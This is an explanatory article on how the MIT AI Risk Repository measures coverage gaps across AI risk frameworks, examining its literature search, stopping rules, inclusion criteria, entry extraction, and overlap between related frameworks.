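# Measuring coverage gaps across AI risk taxonomies

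## What it means to say that AI risk lists leave something out

Governments, companies and academics have published dozens of lists that classify the possible harms of artificial intelligence. Some have three headings, and one, compiled from government regulations and company policies, has more than 300. The lists overlap and often use different names for the same problem, and each omits harms that others include. Since 2024 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has collected such lists in a public database, sorted their contents into common categories and counted how many lists mention each category.

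In *The AI Risk Repository*, published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues reported that 3% of the AI risk lists they examined mention AI welfare, which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be able to feel. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, for example by colluding or setting off failures in one another, appear in 7%, and unfair discrimination appears in 63%. Slattery and colleagues suggest that future lists might need to cover more ground, but whether that follows depends on exactly what the researchers counted.

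### How two documents become 3%

A *framework* is a published document that proposes its own list, taxonomy or classification of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues reviewed existing frameworks, so their paper is a *meta-review*, a review of frameworks or other reviews rather than primary data about harm. They also built a *risk repository*, a public database of risks extracted from many frameworks. It is "living" because the team has kept updating it since publication.

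Two frameworks in the database mention AI welfare. The older is *Managing the ethical and risk implications of rapid advances in artificial intelligence*, a 2016 literature review by Meek, Barham and colleagues at Portland State University. In a passage on what they call robot rights, they report arguments against granting rights to artificial agents, including that designers can build such agents to feel no pain. They then ask when a simulation of life becomes equivalent to natural life, and whether it should then have the same rights and responsibilities.

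The MIT team copied this passage into a row of its database under the name "AI rights and responsibilities". PromptRiskDB, an outside website, reproduces the row in *AI rights and responsibilities*. A row like this is an *entry*, meaning one risk category or sub-category copied from a framework into a repository. The MIT database holds 1,725 entries.

Coders sort the entries using a *coding scheme*, a set of defined categories with rules for assigning entries to them. Using the MIT scheme, the coder put the robot-rights passage under "AI welfare and rights", recorded AI as the cause of the risk, and left the intent and timing open. Naming AI as the cause seems odd, since people would be the ones wronging a machine by denying it rights, but the 3% depends only on the category.

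The more recent of the two documents, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), is broader. It lists 13 categories of large-scale risk drawn from 86 papers. One category, "Harms to non-humans", covers both harm to animals and the development of AI capable of suffering. The document almost certainly received its mark for AI welfare because of the reference to suffering AI. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery co-wrote both this paper and the repository paper.

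The database covers 74 frameworks, but two contained nothing the coders could use, which leaves 72. The published 3% is a *document share*, the percentage of frameworks with at least one entry in a category. It represents two of the 72 frameworks, or 2.8% before rounding. The 7% for multi-agent risks represents five of the 72. Each framework adds 1.4 percentage points however much or little it contains on the subject, so a single passage that opens with objections to robot rights counts as much as a whole report on machine suffering would.

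An *entry share* is the percentage of all entries that fall in a category. For AI welfare it is below 1%, and the category probably has just three entries, because Slattery and colleagues' breakdown of it by cause comes out in exact thirds. Which categories look rare can depend on whether we count entries or frameworks. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between AI developers or between states, appears in three times as many frameworks as multi-agent risks do (21% against 7%) but supplies fewer of the entries (1% against 3%).

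A *coverage gap* is a category in a stated scheme that few or no documents in a stated set mention. For example, AI welfare is a coverage gap when these 72 documents are compared against the MIT scheme.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT FutureTech, which studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing, run the repository with colleagues at the University of Queensland, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work. The authors state that the funder had no role in the design, analysis or reporting.

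The MIT team wants its repository to serve as a common frame of reference, because people who write about AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. "Privacy" may mean that a model does not leak its training data, or that a citizen is free from government surveillance. The team also wants to show which risks are neglected. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, described the database as a checklist. He hoped it would help the team notice if everyone focused on one type of risk and overlooked others "of similar importance".

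A count of mentions does not measure how likely or severe a risk is, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could capture neither. The team asked experts about severity in a separate survey. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in 60% of frameworks but competitive dynamics in only 21%, so how often a risk is mentioned is a poor guide to its severity.

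The team sorts the entries in two ways. Its Causal Taxonomy records how a risk comes about:

- Entity: a human, an AI system, or other.
- Intent: the outcome is intentional, unintentional, or other.
- Timing: the risk occurs before deployment, after deployment, or other.

"Other" covers mixed cases and entries whose wording leaves the matter unclear. The Domain Taxonomy classifies entries by the kind of hazard or harm, using seven *domains* divided into 24 *subdomains*. When a risk fits several subdomains, the coder has to pick the most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits under both misinformation and malicious use. The team adapted both schemes from earlier frameworks. Coders could assign a cause to 1,480 of the 1,725 entries and a domain to 1,506.

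| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
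| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

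The database has grown over four versions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists their dates, and the initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) gives the totals for the second version. Totals for the third come from *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Burges Salmon.

| Version | Frameworks | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 23 |
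| December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The *Patterns* paper describes the December 2025 version, which seems to be the latest. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide to its resources still listed no newer one. The initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a new tool, released in 2026, for browsing the data, which shows risks alongside incidents and governance documents. Some of the project's pages still give the April 2025 total of 65 frameworks, so readers who look up the numbers will find conflicting totals.

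### Why a gap is always relative

A risk can be counted as rare only if at least one document in the collection names it and the coding scheme has a category for it. The two main findings depend on both conditions, which are easy to overlook.

The scheme had no subdomain for multi-agent risks until April 2025, so nobody could have reported a gap in their coverage before then, however few frameworks discussed them. All five frameworks that now count towards the 7% joined the database in April 2025 or later. They make up 28% of the 18 frameworks added since then, while none of the 54 usable earlier frameworks counts. Earlier authors may not have had interacting AI systems in mind, in which case the subject is new and frameworks are catching up. It is also possible that some of them did, and that coders filed the relevant entries under another heading before the multi-agent one existed, in which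 case the 7% is partly a product of filing.

AI welfare was in the scheme from the start, but only one of the 43 frameworks in the original database, the robot-rights review of 2016, has a mark in that column. If the search had missed that review, the team might never have created the category. When researchers build a scheme from the entries themselves, every category contains at least one document, and a risk that no framework mentions does not show up as a gap. The lowest score in the table is therefore one document, or 1.4%, rather than zero.

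A risk can also appear in the documents without having its own row in the table. The database includes a 2023 paper by Coghlan and Parker, *Harm to nonhuman animals from AI*, which distinguishes intentional harms to animals, unintentional harms and benefits that animals miss out on. The scheme has no subdomain for animals, so the coders put the paper under environmental harm, which is defined with reference to the energy use of data centers and the carbon footprint of hardware. The paper therefore counts toward the unremarkable 38% score for environmental harm. The published table doesn't show how many frameworks consider animals, though the documents might.

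The choice of documents also matters because many frameworks are narrow on purpose. The typical framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which deals only with multi-agent risks, covers one, as does the paper on animals. Thirteen of the 74 documents are about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A benchmark that tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers has no particular reason to discuss the chatbot's moral status, so the omission is weak evidence of an oversight. The same omission from a general survey of the dangers of advanced AI would be stronger evidence, but the document share counts both equally.

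How much even the most thorough list leaves out depends on which documents are in the collection. When the repository launched in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced that the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks identified across all of them. In the current version, the broadest framework covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, missing about 17%. If both figures refer to subdomains, the improvement came entirely from documents the team added later, since no older framework became more thorough.

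Measuring what AI risk lists leave out requires five choices: which documents to collect, what counts as a separate entry within a document, which categories to use, how to code each entry, and whether to count documents or entries.

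## Choosing the documents: searches and inclusion rules

The figure for AI welfare is based on only two documents, so it depends heavily on which documents the MIT team found and accepted. One more paper on the subject would raise it from 2.8% to 4.1%, whereas one more on discrimination would leave that category at 63%. The team gathered documents by searching databases, following citations and asking experts, then applied a list of exclusion rules.

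### The database search

Slattery and colleagues registered a protocol, a public plan of how they would conduct the review, in April 2024. On April 4 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without peer review: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. They limited the search to English. To come up, a record needed at least one term from each of three groups in its title, abstract or keywords:

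- the subject: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- the kind of document: "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- the danger: "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records from the databases | 13,171 |
| Records from citation searching and the first round of expert consultation | 4,192 |
| Unique records | 17,288 |
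| Records screened by title and abstract | 7,945 |
| Records left unread | 9,343 |
| Documents read in full | 91 |
| Documents included | 43 |

More than half of the records went unread. One team member screened every record that came from citations and experts, so the unread ones must have come from the databases. About 71% of the database results were therefore never read.

The team used ASReview, a free program for *active learning*, to choose what to read. A reviewer labels some records as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns from the labels, ranks the remaining records by likely relevance and presents the top one. It updates the ranking as the reviewer labels more records. If this works, the relevant records turn up early, and the reviewer can stop long before screening them all.

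Two reviewers worked independently. Each began by labeling a random 1% of the database records, 264 in total, to train the program. The first model, a simple one, scored each abstract by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere and treating each word as separate evidence for or against relevance.

Before screening began, the reviewers compared their judgments on 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 (91%). This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because only about one in a hundred of the records they went on to screen merited a full reading. The sample therefore probably contained nothing relevant, and two people who rejected everything would have agreed every time. In both disagreements, one reviewer wanted to keep the record. At the next stage, one reviewer read the 91 full texts and a colleague checked a tenth of them, about nine documents, with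 complete agreement.

### When to stop reading

The rules for stopping came from Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, a guide to active learning for people who are not statisticians. Reviewers should continue until four conditions all hold:

- They have found every "key paper" on a short list drawn up beforehand.
- They have screened at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant, judging by the random sample.
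- They have screened at least 10% of the records.
- The last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

The MIT reviewers met three of the conditions but not the one about key papers. Three of the four key papers had appeared, but the model had ranked the last one several thousand places further down, which Slattery and colleagues attributed to a bug. The SAFE procedure requires reviewers to change models at this point anyway, in case the first model misses relevant records. The reviewers switched to a neural network that compares the meaning of sentences as well as their words, and the missing paper appeared within the first two records. They continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. Finally, they rechecked records they had rejected, starting with the most promising, and stopped after another 50 without finding a relevant one.

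Without the list of key papers, the other conditions would have let the reviewers stop while a paper they knew to be relevant was still thousands of places away. But a relevant paper missing from the list could have been just as far away, and the reviewers would not have known. The four key papers deal with language models, artificial general intelligence, sources of AI risk and society-wide risks. None of them is marked for AI welfare or multi-agent risks in the finished database. Finding all four therefore shows that the search reached well-known work, but it is a weak test of whether the search reached work on neglected risks.

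Boetje and van de Schoot presented their stopping rules to 26 specialists, who considered 50 irrelevant records in a row, combined with a minimum percentage, a reasonable threshold. They stress that their numbers are only examples, advise a longer run when missing a study would be serious, and acknowledge that they did not compare the procedure with alternatives.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) had already tested the 50-record rule on its own in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*. They took 21 completed reviews, mostly medical, for which they knew which records were relevant, and simulated the screening of each review 100 times. In 39% of cases, the rule had the simulated reviewer stop before reaching the target of 95% of the relevant records.

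The rule is flawed because it tracks the proportion of relevant records among those remaining instead of *recall*, the number of relevant records found divided by the number that exist. A long run of irrelevant records suggests that this proportion is small, but a small proportion of a very large set of records can still be a lot of documents, especially compared with a small number already found.

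The database search contributed 21 documents to the MIT collection. If another 21 eligible documents lay among the 9,343 unread records, recall would be only 50%, yet a random draw of 50 unread records would still contain none of them 89% of the time. The reviewers' 50 were the records the program ranked as most likely to be relevant, not a random draw, so finding none eligible is stronger evidence that few were missed than this calculation implies. How much stronger depends on how good the ranking was, and the first model's ranking had just misplaced a key paper.

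Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a statistical test instead. The reviewer stops using the ranking, draws records at random from the unread pile and asks how surprising the result would be if recall were still below the target. In symbols, the reviewer calculates

p = P(X ≤ k), where X ~ Hypergeometric(N, K, n).

Here N is the number of unread records, n the number drawn, and k the number of relevant records among those drawn. K is the smallest number of relevant unread records that would put recall below the target. The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of each possible result when drawing without replacement. For 95% confidence, the reviewer can stop once p falls below 5%.

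The MIT search found 21 documents. With a target of 95%, K is 2, because missing two documents out of 23 would put recall at 91%. To rule out two eligible documents among 9,343, the reviewers would have had to draw about 7,250 records and find no eligible ones. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that their method saves little effort when relevant records are scarce. The MIT team had a practical reason to stop earlier, but because it did, it cannot say what share of the eligible documents it found.

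Specialists disagree on whether stopping early is acceptable. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues argue in a later commentary, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024), that reviewers cannot reliably judge what they have missed by counting consecutive rejections. They cite simulations in which the worst 5% of runs under the 50-record rule found as little as 53% of the relevant records. They also note that Cochrane, whose handbook sets the standard for medical reviews, does not recommend early stopping. But Boetje and van de Schoot point out that people who read everything typically miss about 10% of relevant records anyway. The simulations also tested the 50-record rule alone, without the key papers, the change of model or the citation searching that the MIT team added, so the 39% failure rate does not directly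 apply to the team's review.

### What the search missed

Slattery and colleagues list how each document reached them, which allows a more direct check of the search. At least 13 of the documents that came from citations or experts were on arXiv before April 4, 2024, the day the team searched it. The team later judged all 13 eligible, but the search had missed them. It therefore found at most 21 of the 34 eligible documents it could have found, or 62%. The true figure is probably lower, because this check ignores papers in journals that Scopus covers.

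Slattery and colleagues say that the four stopping conditions aim to catch 95% of relevant records. That target applies only to screening. The database search can miss a relevant document before then if its title, abstract and keywords lack the search terms, so the team also needed the other routes it used to find documents.

The titles of some documents the search missed suggest a mismatch with the search terms. Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) has "dangerous", while the search used "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Slattery and colleagues found it by following citations and later used it as the starting point for their Causal Taxonomy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, has "safety" and was suggested by an expert. So was *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, which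 is among the ten most cited documents in the collection. Slattery and colleagues list "overview" among their search terms, but their published search string does not include it. Titles alone cannot show why the search missed these documents, because it also covered abstracts and keywords, but it could not find a document that lacked the right words in all three places.

Other documents were missed even though they matched the search terms. *AI Hazard Management: A Framework for the Systematic Management of Root Causes for AI Risks*, by Schnitzer and colleagues, has a term from every group in its title and had been on arXiv since October 2023. It was added to the database in April 2025, after someone suggested it. Either a reviewer had rejected it or nobody had read its record.

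For measuring gaps, it matters whether the search misses documents at random or misses some subjects more than others. The second is quite likely, because work on some subjects can describe what could go wrong without using the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Philosophers who write about how people should treat AI systems tend to discuss moral status, sentience and rights. Work on AI's energy use often appears under "sustainability" or "carbon footprint", and lawyers may write about effects on fundamental rights.

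The search found some work on ethics, but it was more likely to find papers that use the language of risk. It found Thilo Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* and a framework for ethical AI at the United Nations. It also found the 2016 review with the passage on robot rights, which has "ethical and risk implications" in its title. A similar review with only "ethical implications" in its title would have needed one of the three danger words in its abstract or keywords.

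Adding "ethics", "impact", "rights" and "sustainability" to the search would have reduced this bias but also produced many more records. The team was already leaving most of its database results unread, and it says it chose its terms to balance completeness against irrelevant results. It also excluded documents that discuss the impacts or consequences of AI without naming specific risks, so it would have rejected some of the extra records anyway.

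### Where the 74 documents came from

The database search supplied 28% of the current collection. Citation searching supplied 18%, and experts and other users suggested the remaining 54%.

| Route | Documents | Usable documents | With AI welfare | With multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Citation searching | 13 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggestions before the first release | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
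| Suggestions after the first release | 31 | 31 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 74 | 72 | 2 | 5 |

All five documents that cover multi-agent risks appeared after April 4, 2024, so the database search could not have found them. The 7% for multi-agent risks therefore depends entirely on which recent documents people suggested. A new search might raise the percentage by finding more frameworks that discuss interacting AI systems, or lower it by finding many new ones that do not.

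The team asks authors whose frameworks are already in the database, and other experts, to suggest documents. Anyone can also submit one through the team's website. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, at least one reviewer checks each suggestion against the criteria, and the public spreadsheet records acceptances and rejections. The team accepted 22 of 44 suggestions between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of 78 from then until December 2025. The later suggestions may have been less suitable, or the reviewers may have become stricter.

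This route is good at finding reports that databases do not index, including those from governments and companies. It also favors work that the team and its contacts already know. Two of the five documents on multi-agent risks share an author with the repository paper: the taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) by Anwar and colleagues, including Stephen Casper. This overlap is not improper, but a team with other contacts would have built a somewhat different collection.

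The documents also come from a limited set of countries. Twenty-two have a corresponding author in the United States, 14 in the United Kingdom, 11 in China and 8 in Germany, and these four countries account for 74% of the collection. One document is from Brazil, the only Latin American country represented, and none is from Africa. Google DeepMind is the most common affiliation, with six documents.

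The team accepted only documents in English because it lacked the resources to find and translate others. The database still includes documents from China, such as a national framework from a government standards committee, but it omits work that researchers and officials published only in other languages. A risk discussed mainly in Chinese or Spanish will therefore appear rare in the database or be missing from it.

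### What the rules exclude

Of the 91 documents that reached a full reading, 48 failed. To qualify, a document had to propose its own structured list of AI risks that applies across several locations and industries. The team excluded:

- documents about a single sector or location
- documents about one very specific AI tool, such as the image generator DALL-E
- documents that only discuss other people's frameworks
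- book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials
- documents about the process of assessing risk, or about sources of risk in very abstract terms
- documents about a single category of risk

Slattery and colleagues added the last two rules after registering their protocol. Reviewers register protocols so that they cannot adjust the rules, even unconsciously, to suit what they find. The team disclosed the change and said they made it to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule against single-category documents does influence which risks look neglected, though nothing suggests that the team intended this.

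A well-established risk such as discrimination appears in most general frameworks, so excluding specialist papers on it has little effect on its score. A newer or less popular risk, however, may appear mainly in specialist papers. Slattery and colleagues cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, to support their call for more attention to AI welfare. That paper is not in the database, and a strict reading of the inclusion rule would exclude it because it deals with one category of risk.

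If the team had admitted five papers devoted to AI welfare, the category would have appeared in 7 of 77 documents (9.1%) instead of 2 of 72. It would still be uncommon but no longer the rarest category in the table, as it would rank above multi-agent risks, which would fall to 6.5%.

This example is a little unfair to the rule, however, because it admits specialist papers on only one subject. Without the rule, the team would also have had to include specialist papers on discrimination, privacy, disinformation and other subjects, some of which have enormous literatures. If it had added 95 papers on discrimination along with the five on AI welfare, discrimination would have risen from 63% to 81%, and AI welfare would have reached only 4.1%. The percentages would then mostly reflect how many specialist papers exist on each subject. The rule makes the documents more alike, so the count more clearly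 measures which risks people include when they set out to list the risks of AI in general. It also kept the work manageable for a small team.

The drawback is that a low score in the database could mean either that researchers have ignored a risk or that they have written a good deal about it in specialist documents, but general frameworks don't reflect that work. The first problem calls for more research, while the second could be solved by reading what already exists. Reporting general and specialist documents in separate columns would help to tell the two apart.

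Slattery and colleagues also applied the rule inconsistently. Without explaining why, they admitted the Hammond report on multi-agent risks and Coghlan and Parker's paper on animals, the only two documents in the database with a mark in just one subdomain.

One possible explanation is that what counts as "a single category" depends on how broad the categories are. Hammond and colleagues divide their subject into failures of coordination, conflict and collusion, and discuss factors that contribute to each. The multi-agent subdomain was added to the MIT scheme in the same update as their report, so the report may well have looked like a framework with several categories when it was reviewed. Coghlan and Parker's several kinds of harm to animals likewise share one subdomain, environmental harm. By the same reasoning, a paper that distinguished several ways of wronging an AI system should also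 qualify.

Removing the exceptions changes the results slightly. Without the Hammond report, multi-agent risks appear in 4 of 71 documents (5.6%) instead of 5 of 72 (6.9%). Without the paper on animals, environmental harm drops from 38% to 37%. The exceptions matter more when comparing the two rarest categories, because the sample includes a specialist document on multi-agent risks but none on AI welfare.

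The other rules have exceptions as well. The collection includes a framework for public administration, a paper on the ethics of ChatGPT and a report on a credit risk model, though the coders found nothing they could use in the report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's additions of December 2025 include documents on robots and other physical AI systems, AI agents that do scientific research and public chatbots. One of the four key papers is called *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, even though a rule excludes some documents about sources of risk. These decisions may be defensible, since the rules leave room for judgment about what counts as a sector, a tool or an abstract discussion. But another team could apply the same rules and end up with a different collection.

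Looking only at clearly broad documents can reduce the influence of these borderline cases. Sixteen of the 72 documents cover at least half of the 24 subdomains. Two of those 16 mention multi-agent risks, and one of the two also mentions AI welfare. The other 14 mention neither. These omissions are harder to explain by narrow scope, although the group is so small that each document accounts for six percentage points.

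## Turning documents into countable entries, and counting the same risk twice

For each document the MIT team accepted, someone had to decide which headings and passages counted as separate risks. A report might name a risk in a heading and then split it under five sub-headings. One reader could count one risk, another five, and a third six by including the main heading. The total of 1,725 entries depends on many decisions like this.

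### Copying out the risks

Slattery and colleagues report that five team members did the original extraction, using a spreadsheet with fields for the name and description of each risk category and sub-category, and for the page number. The five first practiced on randomly chosen documents and adjusted the spreadsheet over several rounds, then worked individually and met regularly to settle difficult cases. Since the second version, one person has done both the extraction and the coding for updates, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

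The extractors had to keep each framework's own categories and wording. This rule comes from grounded theory, a social research method that builds categories from the material instead of starting with the researcher's own. As the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* notes, the rule makes the entries easy to check because each one comes with quotes and page numbers. It also means that the database inherits each framework's divisions, whether fine or coarse.

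Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract every document would have reduced the risk of bias or error. Because only one person did, nobody knows how often a second extractor would have divided a document the same way.

The database also includes 245 entries that the coders set aside when they coded the causes of risks. They found 136 too vague and judged that 87 did not describe a risk. No reason is given for the other 22. All 245 still count toward the total of 1,725 risks, including the 87 that the coders judged not to be risks, which make up about one in twenty entries.

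The total number of entries is a poor guide to how many counted in the domain tables. The coders gave no domain to 219 entries, and an entry without a domain cannot mark its document as covering one. This may work against frameworks that list risks in a few words, because a coder has less to go on when a document only names a risk than when it explains the risk in a paragraph.

### Fine and coarse lists

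Slattery and colleagues count both categories and sub-categories as entries, so a broad heading and the risks listed under it can all add to the total. As the MIT team reproduces it, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has six broad areas containing 20 risks. Counting only the risks would give 20 entries, but counting both levels gives 26. For example, "Malicious Uses" would be one entry, and the four kinds of malicious use under it would be four more.

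Some of these headings are too broad for any one subdomain, and the coders assigned some entries only to a domain. Such headings add to the total without affecting the subdomain counts. Others may fit a subdomain well enough that the same risk counts there twice. AI welfare probably has three entries from two documents, which would mean that one document contributed two. Calculating a total without the broad headings would require filtering them out of the public spreadsheet.

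The spreadsheet has room for only two levels, which causes the opposite problem with very detailed frameworks. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng et al., 2024) has more than 300 categories. The team added it and 12 other documents in December 2024, but all 13 together supplied only about 300 entries, so the extractor must have left out the paper's most detailed level. If the extractor had copied the full list, it would now make up roughly one entry in seven.

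The size of the database has changed more because of how finely the documents divide their subject than because of the number of documents. The August 2024 figure below comes from MIT Sloan, the university's business school. The December 2024 figure is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's estimate, and the later figures are differences between published totals.

| Version | Frameworks added | Entries added | Entries per framework |
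|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 540 | 60 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 113 | 13 |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's version list gives about 600 new entries for April 2025 and about 200 for December 2025. Those figures add up to more than the published total, so the team may have rounded them up or removed some older entries.

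Nine documents supplied nearly a third of the database. They include IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* and a long catalog of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues, written to support technical standards. The nine documents account for only 16% of the marks in the table that shows which framework covers which subdomain, where a framework gets one mark for a subdomain no matter how many entries it has on it.

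Dividing risks finely also explains why multi-agent risks have more entries than competitive dynamics despite appearing in far fewer frameworks. The multi-agent subdomain has roughly 45 entries from five documents, or about nine per document. Hammond and colleagues' three kinds of failure and seven contributing factors alone are enough for ten entries. Competitive dynamics has about 20 entries from some 15 documents. Most frameworks that cover an AI race seem to have only one entry for it.

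A specialist on interacting AI systems can reasonably separate collusion from conflict, and someone writing a general survey can reasonably combine them. But the number of entries then depends partly on how detailed the most thorough documents are, and one new document can change it considerably.

### 1,725 mentions

Slattery and colleagues give each entry its own row and call the entries "distinct risks", but many rows describe the same risk. Other descriptions are also easy to misread. MIT Sloan described the first version as containing "777 different risks", and Burges Salmon reported "1,612 unique risk entries" for the third.

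Unfair discrimination, for example, accounts for 6% of the entries that have a domain, or about 90 rows. Some of these rows describe different problems, such as biased hiring and wrongful arrest, while others describe the same problem under different names. The team was right, for its purposes, not to merge them, because a database with a single row for discrimination would not show how many frameworks mention the subject or how their descriptions differ.

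An entry is therefore best understood as a mention of a risk. The database contains 1,725 mentions, including those the coders set aside. The number of different risks they describe is unknown and has no single correct value, because it depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same risk. If all descriptions in the same MIT subdomain count as one risk, there are 24 risks.

A document share is supposed to measure repetition across documents. If 45 groups of authors each list discrimination as an AI risk, we learn more than if one group does. This assumes that the groups decided independently, but some did not.

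### Frameworks that repeat one another

A *framework family* is a set of frameworks that share authors or descend from one another, and so are not independent mentions of a risk. Five families are easy to find in the MIT collection:

- Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the frameworks: *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), the 2022 taxonomy, and *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023).
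- Bernd Wirtz and colleagues, at a German university of public administration, published one framework in 2020 and another in 2022.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).
- MLCommons, an organization that develops AI benchmarks, published versions 0.5 and 1.0 of its safety benchmark.
- The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appears as both the interim report of 2024 and the full report of 2025.

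The MIT team knew about at least one of these overlaps. It used Weidinger's 2022 paper as the starting point for its own categories and borrowed definitions from the other two papers because they described "near-identical risks". All three still count as separate frameworks in the document shares.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they review existing reviews. Several reviews of a treatment may include the same clinical trial, and an analyst who combines the reviews will count the trial's patients several times. Lunny, Pieper and colleagues (2021), in *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews*, warn that this overstates the sample size and makes the result look more precise than it is. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* explains that the margin of error shrinks even though nobody has collected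 new data.

Dawid Pieper and colleagues proposed a measure of this overlap in 2014, called the *corrected covered area* (CCA). The analyst draws a table with a row for each study and a column for each review, and marks which reviews include which studies. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity*, a dental review that uses the measure, gives the formula:

CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

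N is the number of marks in the table, r is the number of rows and c is the number of columns. The first mark in each row is a study's first appearance, so N − r is the number of repeats. A full table would have rc marks, of which rc − r would be repeats. The CCA is therefore the actual number of repeats divided by the largest possible number. It is 0% if no two reviews share a study and 100% if all of them include every study. By Pieper's convention, a CCA above 15% is very high.

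Overlap across a whole collection of reviews can be moderate even when two of them are nearly the same. *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma*, for example, covers six reviews that include 95 different studies, which appear 137 times in total. That makes 42 repeats out of a possible 475, or 8.8%, which counts as moderate. However, 20 of the 24 studies in one review also appear in a single other review.

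### Applying the measure to AI risk lists

The same calculation works for AI risk frameworks if the rows are subdomains and the columns are frameworks. Slattery and colleagues publish the necessary table of marks. Weidinger's three papers have 13, 13 and 15 marks, or 41 in total, and between them they cover 15 subdomains:

CCA = (41 − 15) / (45 − 15) = 26/30 = 87%

The first two papers cover the same 13 subdomains. The third covers those 13 and two more, pollution of the information ecosystem and AI pursuing its own goals.

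| Family | Frameworks | Marks (N) | Subdomains covered (r) | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger | 3 | 41 | 15 | 87% |
| International AI Safety Report | 2 | 22 | 12 | 83% |
| Wirtz | 2 | 21 | 14 | 50% |
| MLCommons | 2 | 12 | 8 | 50% |
| Hendrycks | 2 | 12 | 9 | 33% |

For the whole collection, 607 marks across 24 subdomains and 72 frameworks give a CCA of 583/1,704, or 34%. The medical convention, which would class this overlap as very high, does not carry over to the MIT table. A medical table may have hundreds of rows, each for a single study, so two reviews that share a row share the same patients. The MIT table has only 24 rows, and two frameworks that both cover privacy may have nothing else in common. With about eight marks per framework in so few rows, a good deal of overlap is unavoidable. The 34% is little more than a restatement of the average framework's coverage of the scheme,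 which is 35%.

It is also a poor baseline for the families, because the calculation for a family leaves out subdomains that none of its members mention. Pairs of frameworks are a fairer comparison. The CCA for two frameworks is the number of subdomains they share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Two frameworks drawn at random from the 72 share 3.5 subdomains on average and together cover 13.4, an overlap of about 26%.

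Compared with that figure, the two editions of the International AI Safety Report are clearly versions of one list. They share ten subdomains and differ only in that the interim report also covers overreliance on AI, while the full report also covers lack of capability or robustness. The two Hendrycks papers, at 33%, are barely more alike than two frameworks chosen at random. They share weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and AI pursuing its own goals, but each also covers three subdomains the other doesn't. Treating them as one framework because Hendrycks led both would discard these differences.

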